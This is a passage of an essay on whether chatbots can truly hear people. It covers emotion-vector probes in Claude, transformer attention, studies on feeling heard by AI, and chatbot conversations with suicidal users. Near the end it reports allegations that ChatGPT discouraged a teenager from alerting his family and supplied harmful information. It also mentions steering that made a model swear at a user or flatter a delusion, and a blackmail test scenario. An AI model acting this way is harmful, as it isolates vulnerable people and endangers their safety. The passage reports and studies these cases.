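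Sofroniew and colleagues, who wrote the chest-pain message, used probes to look for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work for the model's developer, so they could examine activations that outsiders can't see.

### How to find "afraid" in a list of numbers

The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, they had the model write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 stories in all. Most of the topics were ordinary events, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it in other ways, such as through behaviour, bodily sensations or dialogue. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the emotion came across.

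They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, starting at the fiftieth token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. A subtraction gave the vector for each emotion:

"afraid" vector = average activations for the "afraid" stories − average activations across all the emotions

Subtracting the average of all the stories removes what they have in common, such as being short pieces of English fiction. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, and the "afraid" stories averaged (5, 2) while all the stories averaged (3, 2). The "afraid" vector would be the difference, (2, 0), which points along the first number's axis. A new message with activations of (6, 1) would score higher on "afraid" than one with (2, 4).

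Stories about fear might also differ from other stories in ways unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations for emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions of greatest variation that together accounted for half of the total, and removed those directions from every vector.

The resulting vectors behaved roughly as their names suggest. In a large collection of other documents, each was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The researchers also calculated that the "sad" vector made the model more likely to produce "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and that the "desperate" vector did the same for "urgent" and "bankrupt". The expected vectors were also strongly active on twelve messages that described a situation without naming the target emotion, such as the death of a dog after fourteen years. The name "afraid" therefore refers to a pattern that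 goes with stories about fear, and doesn't imply that the model is frightened.

### A larger dose and a cheerful user

A vector could still be responding to frightening words instead of a frightening situation. To check this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user says how much of a common painkiller they took for a bad back. As the amount rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became steadily more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

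In another message, the user says they feel great and the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more of the medicine. The model's representation of "terrified" was still more active when the dose was dangerous than when it was safe. The early layers showed no clear difference at the number giving the dose. The difference grew in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. It was already present while the model processed the user's words, and became sharper just before the reply.

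The user is equally cheerful at both doses but in different amounts of danger, so "terrified" is tracking the danger here rather than the user's mood. This is good evidence that the model registers vulnerability even when the user doesn't feel that anything is wrong.

People have written a lot about overdoses, so the model may have learned only that large numbers next to this drug's name belong in frightening texts. That would be knowledge of a danger, but not of what the dose means for a particular person. A harder test would keep the dose the same and change the patient, for instance by mentioning that the user's liver is failing. If "terrified" rose then too, the model would have something closer to the constancy that Burge requires of perception.

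The study includes two versions of a roughly similar message about a marriage. The user says things with their partner have been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, and both versions then describe a big anniversary party in the same words. In the early layers, the model's representations of the two versions differed mainly at "hard" or "good". In the later layers, they still differed as the model processed the description of the party, and the representation of "happy" was much lower before the reply in the "hard" version. This resembles the matched pair in which two people ask for help getting out of Saturday, except that the important fact comes one sentence earlier instead of several weeks earlier.

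The later layers also handle cases that simply matching emotion words would get wrong. When a user said they were not feeling an emotion, its vector was active at the emotion's name in the early layers but fell almost to zero in the later ones. In sixteen other texts, two people felt different emotions. When a word such as "her" referred to one of them, the later layers reactivated the representation of that person's emotion, not the other's.

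### The chest-pain message and its reply

In most of these examples, the user's feeling resembles the tone of a suitable reply, so it is hard to tell which one a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote the chest-pain message and seven others to separate the two. One user has lost a job after fifteen years, another plans to drive all night without having slept, and another has just learned that honey never spoils. The researchers measured the vectors at the end of the user's turn and again at the last token before the reply.

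Measurements from the user's turn and from just before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model did not simply carry the user's emotion over into its reply. The researchers then had the model write the first twenty tokens of each reply. Vector activity in those tokens correlated more strongly with the measurement just before the reply (0.87) than with the one from the user's turn (0.59), so the model's activations already contained something like the reply's tone before it started writing. In the chest-pain case, the model thanked the user for sharing this, then wrote "chest pains lasting weeks require proper" before the sample ended.

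"Loving" rose substantially just before the reply in all eight cases, including the one about the person with the honey, who needed nothing. The rise therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to reply warmly rather than the model noticing that someone needed care. "Terrified" is better evidence that the model noticed a danger, because it changed when the danger did.

A model's warmth may not come entirely from the training that turns it into an assistant. In another comparison, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because the AI listens better than their family does. "Loving" and "empathetic" were highly active both in the finished model and in an earlier version trained only to predict text. In the finished model, "weary" and "gloomy" were higher and "elated" was lower. The earlier version's reply expressed honour at the user's trust before any worry about isolation,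 while the finished model's reply began with the worry. The later training seems to have changed how the warmth was expressed more than its amount.

The model also represents the emotions of the two parties in a conversation separately. The researchers generated dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so a high score on one implies little about the other. A model can therefore represent a user's grief while preparing a calm reply, which cognitive empathy requires at a basic level.

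Neither set is specific to the assistant. The same vectors applied whichever party was speaking, and calling the two "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author who keeps track of several characters. A human listener's own feelings, however, differ in kind from their ideas about other people's feelings. The researchers found no representation reserved for the assistant's own emotions, though they couldn't rule out having missed one.

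### No lasting mood

The friend at the kitchen table may still be worrying at bedtime. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting pattern in the model, one that would represent a character's emotional state throughout a conversation, even when the text turned to something else. The ordinary emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, so if the assistant writes a story about a miserable sailor, they represent the sailor's misery.

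The researchers trained a different probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The probe chose among fifteen emotions, so random guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. On new dialogues of the same kind, it was right 76 per cent of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39 per cent when the character discussed a neutral topic. But it failed on ordinary documents, where its activity was very low throughout and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

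A lasting state might exist in a form that such a probe can't read. Or the model might have no lasting state and instead look back at earlier tokens when it needs them. If a widow mentions in her first message that she still cooks for two, the model can use those words fifty messages later, unless the software has cut them from its input. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke, whereas such a model would at best retrieve the news again each time it became relevant.

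Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether this difference matters. It probably doesn't matter much for understanding the widow, since retrieving a fact at the right moment can be as useful as never forgetting it. It matters more for being affected by her, because her friend keeps worrying without being prompted, while the model computes nothing between messages.

The researchers call the patterns they found "functional emotions", because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. They stress that these patterns do not imply subjective experience.

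### What transformer attention computes

The model looks back at earlier tokens by means of transformer attention. For each token, it calculates three further lists of numbers from the activations, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what the current token needs, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is what it passes on. Researchers at Google published the standard formula in 2017:

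Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stand for the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the keys have more entries. For each query, the softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. The model then averages the values using these weights.

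Suppose the model is processing the word "nothing" in the chest-pain message and attends to only three tokens. After division by √d, the scores are 2 for "chest", 1 for "weeks" and 0 for "nothing" itself.

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chest" | 2 | 7.39 | 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67 |
| "weeks" | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 / 11.11 ≈ 0.24 |
| "nothing" | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 11.11 ≈ 0.09 |

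Suppose one entry in the values rises with medical danger: 10 for "chest", 5 for "weeks" and 0 for "nothing". The weighted average is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.09 × 0, or about 7.9. The model's list for "nothing" would then carry a good deal of information about danger, even though the word itself is reassuring. These numbers are invented, and a real model does many such calculations in parallel in every layer, each with its own queries and keys.

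### How much attention the user's words receive

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, measured these weights in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, while it replied to people describing emotional events. They first tested whether its activations contained the emotion. They took 4,000 short descriptions people had written about ten emotions, such as a layoff for "sad" and a mother's death for "devastated", and trained probes on most of them. On the rest, the best probe chose the right emotion 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

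A classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 54.6 per cent, so the model's processing added just nine percentage points to what the vocabulary alone provided. Word counts were slightly better than the activations for telling "afraid" from "terrified", but the activations were better for telling "devastated" from "sad", scoring 75.5 per cent against 66.7.

Next, the researchers gave the model 200 opening messages and told it to reply in a sentence or two as a medical assistant. On average, only 5.8 per cent of its attention went to what the user had written. The rest went to its instructions and formatting (44.7 per cent), a marker at the start of the text (34.8 per cent) and the reply so far (14.7 per cent).

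That may mean little, because the users' messages were short and language models commonly put a lot of weight on the first token, apparently when a calculation has nothing useful to retrieve. Within the user's message, emotional tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others. However, Bollepally and colleagues chose the emotional tokens by how closely the model's own activations matched the emotion, not by asking readers. The result therefore shows that the model gives more weight to tokens it already represents as emotional, which is less surprising. Some of the difference may also come from words such as "the" and "of", which rarely match an emotion and may attract less attention anyway.

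Finally, the researchers compared how closely the user's message and the model's reply matched the direction for the user's emotion. The average match fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It fell in 77 per cent of the conversations, and most for anger and fury. Replies to grateful people matched gratitude slightly better than the original messages had.

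A weaker match isn't necessarily a fault, since a nurse who answers a furious patient shouldn't sound furious. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the model may also have learned to prefer pleasant language. They couldn't tell which explanation was right, because no one rated the replies. Some opening messages also gave the model very little information about the person's emotion. In one story labeled "furious," for example, the person starts by saying only that they spent five hours baking a cake.

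### Whether it could be part of moral attention

The formula weights tokens, including brackets in a computer program, by how useful they are for the model's next step, so none of these percentages measures the unselfish attention that Weil meant. If a swindler asked a model to write a letter to a lonely widow, the words "lonely" and "widow" would probably get a lot of weight because the letter would depend on them. A swindler also gives his victim close attention but has no regard for her.

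Transformer attention could still play a part in moral attention. When Anne notices that her mother, Maggie, has stopped using the stairs, cells in Anne's brain strengthen some signals and weaken others. Anne's regard for Maggie depends on those cells, although the cells themselves have none. If a machine were ever capable of moral attention, transformer attention would probably help make it possible, since it is how something a person said earlier can affect what the model does later.

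Witnessing would require much more of the system as a whole. Its picture of a person would have to become fairer as it learned more, as the mother-in-law's picture of her daughter-in-law does in Iris Murdoch's example, and it would have to care whether that picture was fair. Researchers could test the first requirement with a conversation in which a user is curt for several messages, then mentions that she has been up three nights with her son in hospital. If references to her activated the model's representation of "hostile" before she mentioned this and "worn out" afterwards, the model would have revised its view of her.

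### Whether other models have the same patterns

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined how the 171 vectors relate to one another. The direction in which they vary most runs from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, and a second runs roughly from quiet emotions to intense ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in a 1970s study, positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. The researchers did not find this especially surprising and expected simpler models of word meaning to show something similar.

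Several groups have since looked for this arrangement in other models. The most careful replication is Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). Anthropic had not released its stories or code, so he had Claude write another 205,200 stories to the same design and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained only to predict text. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues tested two smaller models on far fewer stories and compared the results with a different set of human ratings.

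| Model | Pleasantness | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (best layer) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B (best layer) | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The pleasantness result is solid, but the intensity result is less certain. Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated because it appeared only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions. Van der Ben and colleagues found that it depended on which model had written the stories. With stories by Apertus instead of Gemma, neither model's correlation with intensity exceeded 0.21. *Gemotions*, a self-published replication on a compressed version of a larger Gemma model, also found a strong direction for pleasantness, but its second direction ran from tranquil to spiteful emotions.

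However, an orderly map of emotion words isn't much evidence that a model understands people, because much of the map reflects which words occur together in stories. Hollowell repeated his analysis using only the fixed list of numbers, or vector, that Gemma assigns to each token before the first layer. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" were already almost identical, and the correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was already 0.48. Intensity was mostly absent at that stage, so it had to be added by the layers.

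The findings that bear most directly on vulnerability have less support. Hollowell tested the twelve messages that describe a situation without naming the emotion, and the expected vector did not score highest for any of them on his strict test. After he corrected for the fact that some vectors score high on everything, the expected one was among the top fifteen for all twelve. But he chose the correction after seeing the failure, so he treats this result as a clue rather than a finding. He also measured at the end of the user's turn, which had been the less informative place in Claude. He did not replicate the analysis of how the dose or the marriage affects individual tokens, so those results still come from one study of one model by the company that made it.

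### What a probe can prove

Anyone who looks for 171 emotions in this way will get 171 vectors, because the subtraction always produces one. A probe may find only what its makers put in, and these vectors come from Claude's idea of how frightened or grieving people behave in stories. Hollowell quotes the original researchers' warning that such probes "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". A description of a man spending the evening after a funeral putting his late wife's spice jars in order might barely register on the "grief-stricken" probe. The problem can be serious. The failed probe for lasting moods passed its makers' own test but then found almost nothing in ordinary writing.

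Hollowell also checked which token activated each vector most strongly across some 47,000 documents. For 53 per cent of the vectors, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". For random directions, the figure was 66 per cent. Among the documents that activated the vectors most, 148 contained the name of the emotion, but the name was the most strongly activating token in only nine of them. The passages as a whole usually suited the emotion. A vector can therefore help to find an emotional passage, but it does not reliably identify the exact word at which a model represented someone's grief.

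Controls can rule out some of these worries. When Bollepally and colleagues shuffled the emotion labels before training, their probe's score fell to 10.6 per cent, about the level of guessing, so the probe hadn't simply memorised its examples. The dose messages are a better control because they differ more from the stories. None of the 100 story topics was about taking medicine, yet vectors made from those stories responded when a dose became dangerous, so the researchers probably didn't build in that response by accident.

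Another objection is that a model may contain information it never uses. A probe might detect a user's fear in activations that have no effect on the reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues answered this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. In one case, a user believed their paintings predicted the future and had become scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model suggested that these were coincidences and that the user might talk to someone about the anxiety. When the researchers added the "loving" vector, the model called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible". When they subtracted the "calm" vector, it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

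So the vectors can change what the model writes in ways that fit their names. The result also counts against treating "loving" as a measure of care, because when it was turned up, the model complimented a frightened person and left their delusion in place. Evidence from other models is weaker. In *Gemotions*, steering with "calm" or "desperate" changed how often a model chose blackmail in a test scenario by at most five percentage points from its usual 86 per cent. With 100 trials for each setting, that difference could be due to chance.

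Steering shows what happens when researchers strengthen or weaken a vector, but not that the vector's normal activity leads a model to warn someone. A more direct test would suppress the "afraid" and "terrified" vectors while the model reads about the dangerous dose. If the warning disappeared but the reply otherwise stayed sensible, the model would have been using those vectors to recognise the danger. If the model still gave the warning, the vectors would only have accompanied the recognition.

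Researchers could apply the same tools to the young person who mentions a bad night, a skipped meal and other troubles between requests for help. Because the vectors follow the current words, measuring them only before the last reply could miss signs the model registered earlier. Researchers would also need to measure them at each worrying remark. If the relevant vectors rose at every remark but stayed low before the last reply, the model probably registered the signs but did not connect them with the question about pasta.

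## How people respond to being heard by a machine

Users can't see a model's activations, so the widow who writes that she still cooks for two has only the reply to go by, and it may leave her feeling that someone has understood her. Psychologists call this feeling heard, and they measure it by asking people how far a reply made them feel understood, validated and valued. These answers describe people's own experience, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model registered or grasped, and they can't show whether it was affected or could be held accountable. They still matter, because people usually want to be heard when they tell someone their troubles.

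### The same words under two labels

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, distinguished between who wrote a reply and who the recipient thought had written it. Participants described a complicated situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either Bing Chat or a person. The researchers told them it came from an AI or from a person, but sometimes this was untrue. Participants then rated how heard and understood they felt, how accurate the reply was and how connected they felt to the sender.

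The AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. These effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that participants felt about equally heard by the AI and by a person when the replies were labelled truthfully. The AI was also better at detecting emotions. Outside raters found that it kept to emotional support, whereas human responders tended to add practical suggestions, which someone who has just described a terrible row with her sister may not want.

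In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how people's beliefs about who wrote a reply affected their response to it, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing to them. Everyone received an AI-written reply. Across the studies, people who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings. This held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

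The first study found a modest effect (d = 0.34), meaning that the gap between the two groups' average ratings was about a third of the typical spread of ratings within a group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

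Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with a newer model for a class at Stanford and confirmed the main result. The effect was d = 0.47, but the 272 participants left after exclusions were too few to show that it has grown. People who knew they were reading a machine's words still found them very empathic. Both groups' average ratings were above 8 out of 10, and the AI label lowered ratings by less than a point. (Zhao's text and printed output give slightly different averages, but this is true of both.)

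Labelling a reply as human or AI matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or concern. Replies that emphasised understanding got almost the same ratings under both labels, while the other two kinds were rated higher when people thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern. People seem fairly willing to accept that a machine can recognise their distress, but less willing to accept that it cares about it.

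Participants who thought they had a human correspondent also found the reply less empathic and supportive if they suspected that an AI had helped. The suspicion may have spoiled the reply, but nobody had suggested to them that an AI was involved, so people who found a reply hollow may instead have concluded that a machine must have helped. Zhao's replication had too few participants to confirm or rule out the link.

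An experiment on medical advice avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the labels. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice as less empathic when it was labelled "AI" (d = 0.27) or "human + AI" (d = 0.26). These figures suggest that a doctor who admitted to using some AI help would lose about as much perceived empathy as one who had left the whole reply to AI.

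### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Many chose to wait, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks. They expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them feel less lonely. Some waited even when the person would only read what they had written and not reply.

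In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a series of situations, such as going to tell your father how much you care about him and finding that he has died in his sleep. For each one, participants picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", and the labels were always true.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | How often participants chose a person | Lead of AI replies on a seven-point scale |
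|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undergraduate assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Undergraduate assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | Selected good writers, including crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |

The last column shows how much higher participants rated the AI's replies, for overall quality in the first study and for feeling heard in the other two. People chose human replies somewhat more often but felt more heard when they chose the AI. Wenger and colleagues draw the same conclusion from these three studies and a fourth, in which participants described situations from their own lives, although a quarter of the participants in the first study picked the AI deck more often than the human one. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also finds that people still prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate the AI's higher.

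The human replies in the first two studies were a fairly low standard for comparison. Five students each wrote forty replies to imaginary people, and may have been running out of things to say about bereavement by the later ones. When better writers wrote the human replies, most of the AI's lead disappeared. None of the studies compared the AI with a friend who had known the person who died.

Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies, by 0.78 of a point on a five-point scale in the second study. This complicates Perry's argument that a chatbot's sympathy means less because it takes no effort. People apparently judge effort from the text of a reply, so a reply can seem effortful even if nobody worked hard on it. However, perceived effort was more closely linked to feeling heard when the reply came from a person, which suggests that Perry is right that human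 effort has a special value.

### When nobody is there to judge

For some purposes, people may prefer a listener they don't know, or one that isn't a person. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 working adults in the United States. In the first, participants imagined that a traffic jam had made them half an hour late for a job in a university bookshop, and listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They then wrote about this to what they believed was either a colleague or an AI system. Everyone heard the same recorded message of support.

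On scales from 1 to 5, the AI group reported less fear of being judged (3.00 against 3.45), less anxiety (3.19 against 3.73) and less stress (2.97 against 3.39). A second study had similar results with a stranger from a support hotline, so the prospect of facing the colleague the next morning didn't seem to explain the difference. A pilot study had found that people expect much less judgment from AI than from other people. Someone who has embarrassed himself at work may find it easier to tell an AI if he believes it can't think less of him.

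The benefit is harder to find when the human support is real. In the third study, participants described an unpleasant encounter from their own lives to GPT-3.5 Turbo or to another participant, and got one message back. As before, those who wrote to the AI feared judgement less, and Raveendhran and Foulk show that people who feared judgement less also tended to feel better. But they found no significant difference between the two groups in anxiety, stress or negative feelings. In the sixth study, support from a chat with GPT-4o wasn't rated significantly more effective than support from a person.

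The researchers also asked participants to rate how empathic the support was compared with what they had expected, from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning exactly as expected. In the fourth study, everyone talked to the same chatbot. Those who knew it was a chatbot gave it 72 on average, while those who thought it was a hotline worker gave it 65.

This result and Rubin's can both be true, though they look like opposites, because they concern different questions. Suppose someone expects a chatbot's empathy to be worth 3 out of 10 and a hotline worker's to be worth 7. She rates a reply 6 if she thinks the chatbot wrote it and 8 if she thinks the worker did. The chatbot has exceeded her expectations by more, yet she still finds the worker more empathic. If chatbots keep impressing people, people will presumably expect more of them, and Raveendhran and Foulk accept that the advantage may then shrink.

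### Onlookers and regular users

Labelling advice as AI-generated does not always clearly lower its ratings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) showed people advice for a friend facing a break-up, half written by humans and half by GPT-4, and varied the authorship labels. Readers in both experiments rated GPT-4's advice higher for quality, understanding and concern. The first experiment found no significant effect of the label, but the researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly. In the second, which repeated the label on every page, labelling advice as AI-generated lowered its ratings for quality (d = 0.26) and shared feeling (d = 0.21).

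The conflict with earlier work is smaller than the paper suggests. In the first experiment, the average rating was lower under the AI label than under the human label in all eight comparisons, and the researchers applied a stricter test of significance than usual. Their readers were also judging advice to somebody else, so they may have cared less about who wrote it. That can't be the whole explanation. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study of therapy transcripts in which human therapists' words got much higher scores once readers knew they came from a human.

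Nearly all the experiments involve a single reply or a short session, so the difference between one-off messages and lasting use doesn't explain these conflicts either, though regular use might change the results. *Third-party evaluators* describes a study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited whether they believed their partner was an AI or a person.

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected 695 conversations in which 109 office workers talked to language models and rated the replies for empathy. A single poor reply substantially lowered the rating of a whole conversation. People would react similarly to a friend who sympathised for an hour and then forgot which parent had died. When a language model was given the conversations and asked to guess the workers' ratings on a five-level scale, it was right 48.7 per cent of the time. The task was hard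 partly because people had expectations they didn't mention, so a transcript may not show why one person felt heard and another didn't.

Research on companion apps, which people may use for months, has mixed results. Zhao mentions earlier work with colleagues that linked using companions on Character.AI to lower well-being. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to want a companion. Raveendhran and Foulk cite research by De Freitas and others that found companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person.

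A better test would randomly assign lonely people to an openly artificial companion, a telephone volunteer or neither for several months. It would record how often they saw their friends and how they felt. If Maggie felt heard by a chatbot every evening, she might become more cheerful and ring her friends more often, or she might stop ringing them.

### A letter that nobody reads

Suppose the widow writes to her brother in Canada, whom she hasn't spoken to for years. She tells him about the funeral and about still cooking for two, posts the letter, and sleeps well for the first time in weeks. But her brother moved long ago, and the letter is lying unopened in a sorting office.

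Her relief is real. Some of it may have come from putting things into words, and she would have felt that part even if she had left the letter in a drawer. The rest came from thinking her brother now knew, and she would probably lose it if she learned what had happened to the letter. If a psychologist had asked her that week whether she felt heard, she might well have said yes. A high score for feeling heard therefore can't show that anyone, or anything, took in what a person said.

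A reply can also meet one part of the measure without meeting the other two. An outsider can partly check whether the widow was understood by comparing the reply with what she wrote. A reply can validate her grief just by treating it as reasonable, though a chatbot can also validate things it shouldn't, such as a man's belief that his wife has no right to be angry. But for the widow to be valued, someone has to value her. The label most clearly leads people to discount shared feeling and concern, which a machine is least able to back up. This suggests that people aren't merely prejudiced against machines.

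People can also be heard without feeling heard. A doctor might take in everything that matters about a patient's chest pain, say "You need a heart tracing today" and reach for the phone, yet the patient may go home feeling brushed off.

Unlike the sorting office, a chatbot gives a reply that depends on what the letter says. If the widow had written that her husband had left her, a good model would have replied differently. On one view, witnessing partly consists of uptake, which means taking in what someone has said and responding to it. On this view, if the reply is accurate and helps her, something has heard her, whether or not it felt anything. Because comfort isn't the test, the view can explain why the sorting office heard nothing.

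Researchers could test how much feeling heard depends on uptake by sending some people a warm reply written for someone else with a similar problem. If those people felt just as heard, the details they had given would have contributed little. Zhao's replication produced a few mismatches by accident. When one participant gave "Asking about natal charts" as an emotional experience, the model explained what these astrological charts are. Zhao sensibly excluded the eight people who received irrelevant replies, but a larger study could create subtler mismatches on purpose.

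The opposing view is that the widow was writing to her brother, and no reply from anything else, however accurate, can make up for his not having read the letter. The participants who waited for a silent human reader seem to have wanted something similar, since that reader would give them no advice or sympathy, only the knowledge that someone had read about what happened to them. On this view, people who tell their troubles want someone to hear them, and falsely believing that someone is there doesn't give them a witness, even if it comforts them.

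The label experiments support this as an account of what many people want. They can't show that a machine hears nothing, because the label changes what the recipient believes but not the machine. If the label effect disappeared because everyone got used to chatbots, that wouldn't make any chatbot a someone. People's preferences also don't settle what counts as hearing.

The two views are partly about different wishes. If the widow wants to make sense of her grief, an accurate and thoughtful reply may be enough, although Laub would have wanted a listener with reactions of their own. But only her brother can give her what she needs if she wants him to know that her husband is dead.

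### Deception and disclosure

People respond best to the AI's replies when they believe a person wrote them, but any comfort they take then depends on a falsehood, and they would have every right to be furious when they found out. Wenger and colleagues note that some critics consider a machine's expressions of empathy deceptive in any case, because there is no feeling behind them. Saying openly that a machine wrote the reply corrects the false belief about its author, but doesn't prevent every false impression. Most readers will take a chatbot's "My heart aches for you" as a convention, like "Dear Sir", but some may take it literally.

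One reply, which Inzlicht and colleagues also made, is that the empathy should be judged by whether it helps the recipient. The experiments by Wenger and colleagues support part of this, since participants always knew when a reply came from an AI and still found it comforting. Support that openly comes from an AI may be most useful to people who would otherwise tell nobody because they fear being judged.

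This is good evidence against the charge that the comfort must depend on a lie, but weaker evidence that the support does people good, because the experiments mostly record how people felt right after a reply, often about a minor slight or an imaginary loss. They don't show how a widow would feel after a month of such replies, or whether the user with chest pain would see a doctor after feeling heard.

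Disclosure also works only while people remember it. Maggie's memory is failing, so she might understand on Monday that her companion is a program and believe by Thursday that it is a nice young man. Her daughter Anne could remind her, but each reminder might disappoint her. Festor and colleagues see a related danger for people with good memories. If readers credit a machine with empathy even when they know what it is, they may also trust its advice more than they should.

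Hiding a machine's part in a message can also damage trust between people. Perry warns in Workplace Insight's report that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". Suppose the letter reaches the widow's brother after all. He reads it twice, cries, and asks a chatbot to help him answer because he is bad at letters. If she guesses that he had help, she may conclude that he hardly read her letter.

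## What deployed chatbots did when users disclosed suicidal thoughts

Researchers read what participants wrote in those experiments, but when somebody tells a chatbot that they want to die, possibly nobody reads it. Two people who died in 2025 left long records of such conversations, which others found only after the deaths. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and neither record can show what would have happened without the chatbot. But the records help show who knew about the danger and who could have acted on it.

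### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington. She left her job in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. By the autumn she was looking for work, anxious and sleeping badly, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her parents thought the job hunt was the cause. She first used the word "depression" around Thanksgiving, and she died by suicide in early February 2025.

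Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, says that the family, Rottenberg's best friend and her therapist didn't know how bad things were. Rottenberg had been confiding in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Months after her death, the friend asked to see her laptop and found the conversations, which run to nearly 1,800 pages.

Harry did recommend 988, the American crisis line that people can call or text at any hour. Nobody knows whether Rottenberg contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Rottenberg already had a therapist, so advice to find one would not have helped much. Her therapist needed to know what she had told Harry, and only she could pass it on.

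Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. This is plausible, since Raveendhran and Foulk found that people fear judgement less when they confide in an AI, and someone who has found a little relief may feel less need to tell a friend. But Rottenberg might otherwise have told nobody. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, points out that many people keep their struggles to themselves because they think they are a burden. One case can't show which account is right.

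Rottenberg's words eventually reached someone who cared about her, but too late to help. Reiley had to learn much of what happened to her daughter from a log. She and her husband chose not to sue. She has instead borne witness by telling the story publicly, and in a *New York Times* essay in August 2025 she asked whether Harry should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could step in.

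### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of what the public knows about his conversations with ChatGPT comes from the family's *First Amended Complaint*, by the lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues. A complaint sets out one side's claims before a court has tested them.

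The lawyers allege that Adam first asked ChatGPT about geometry, then wrote to it about loneliness, and later about suicide. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot allegedly replied that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, but "I've seen it all". Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The lawyers also say it gave him practical information it should have refused to provide, and that in their last conversation it told him it knew what he was asking and "won't look away from it".

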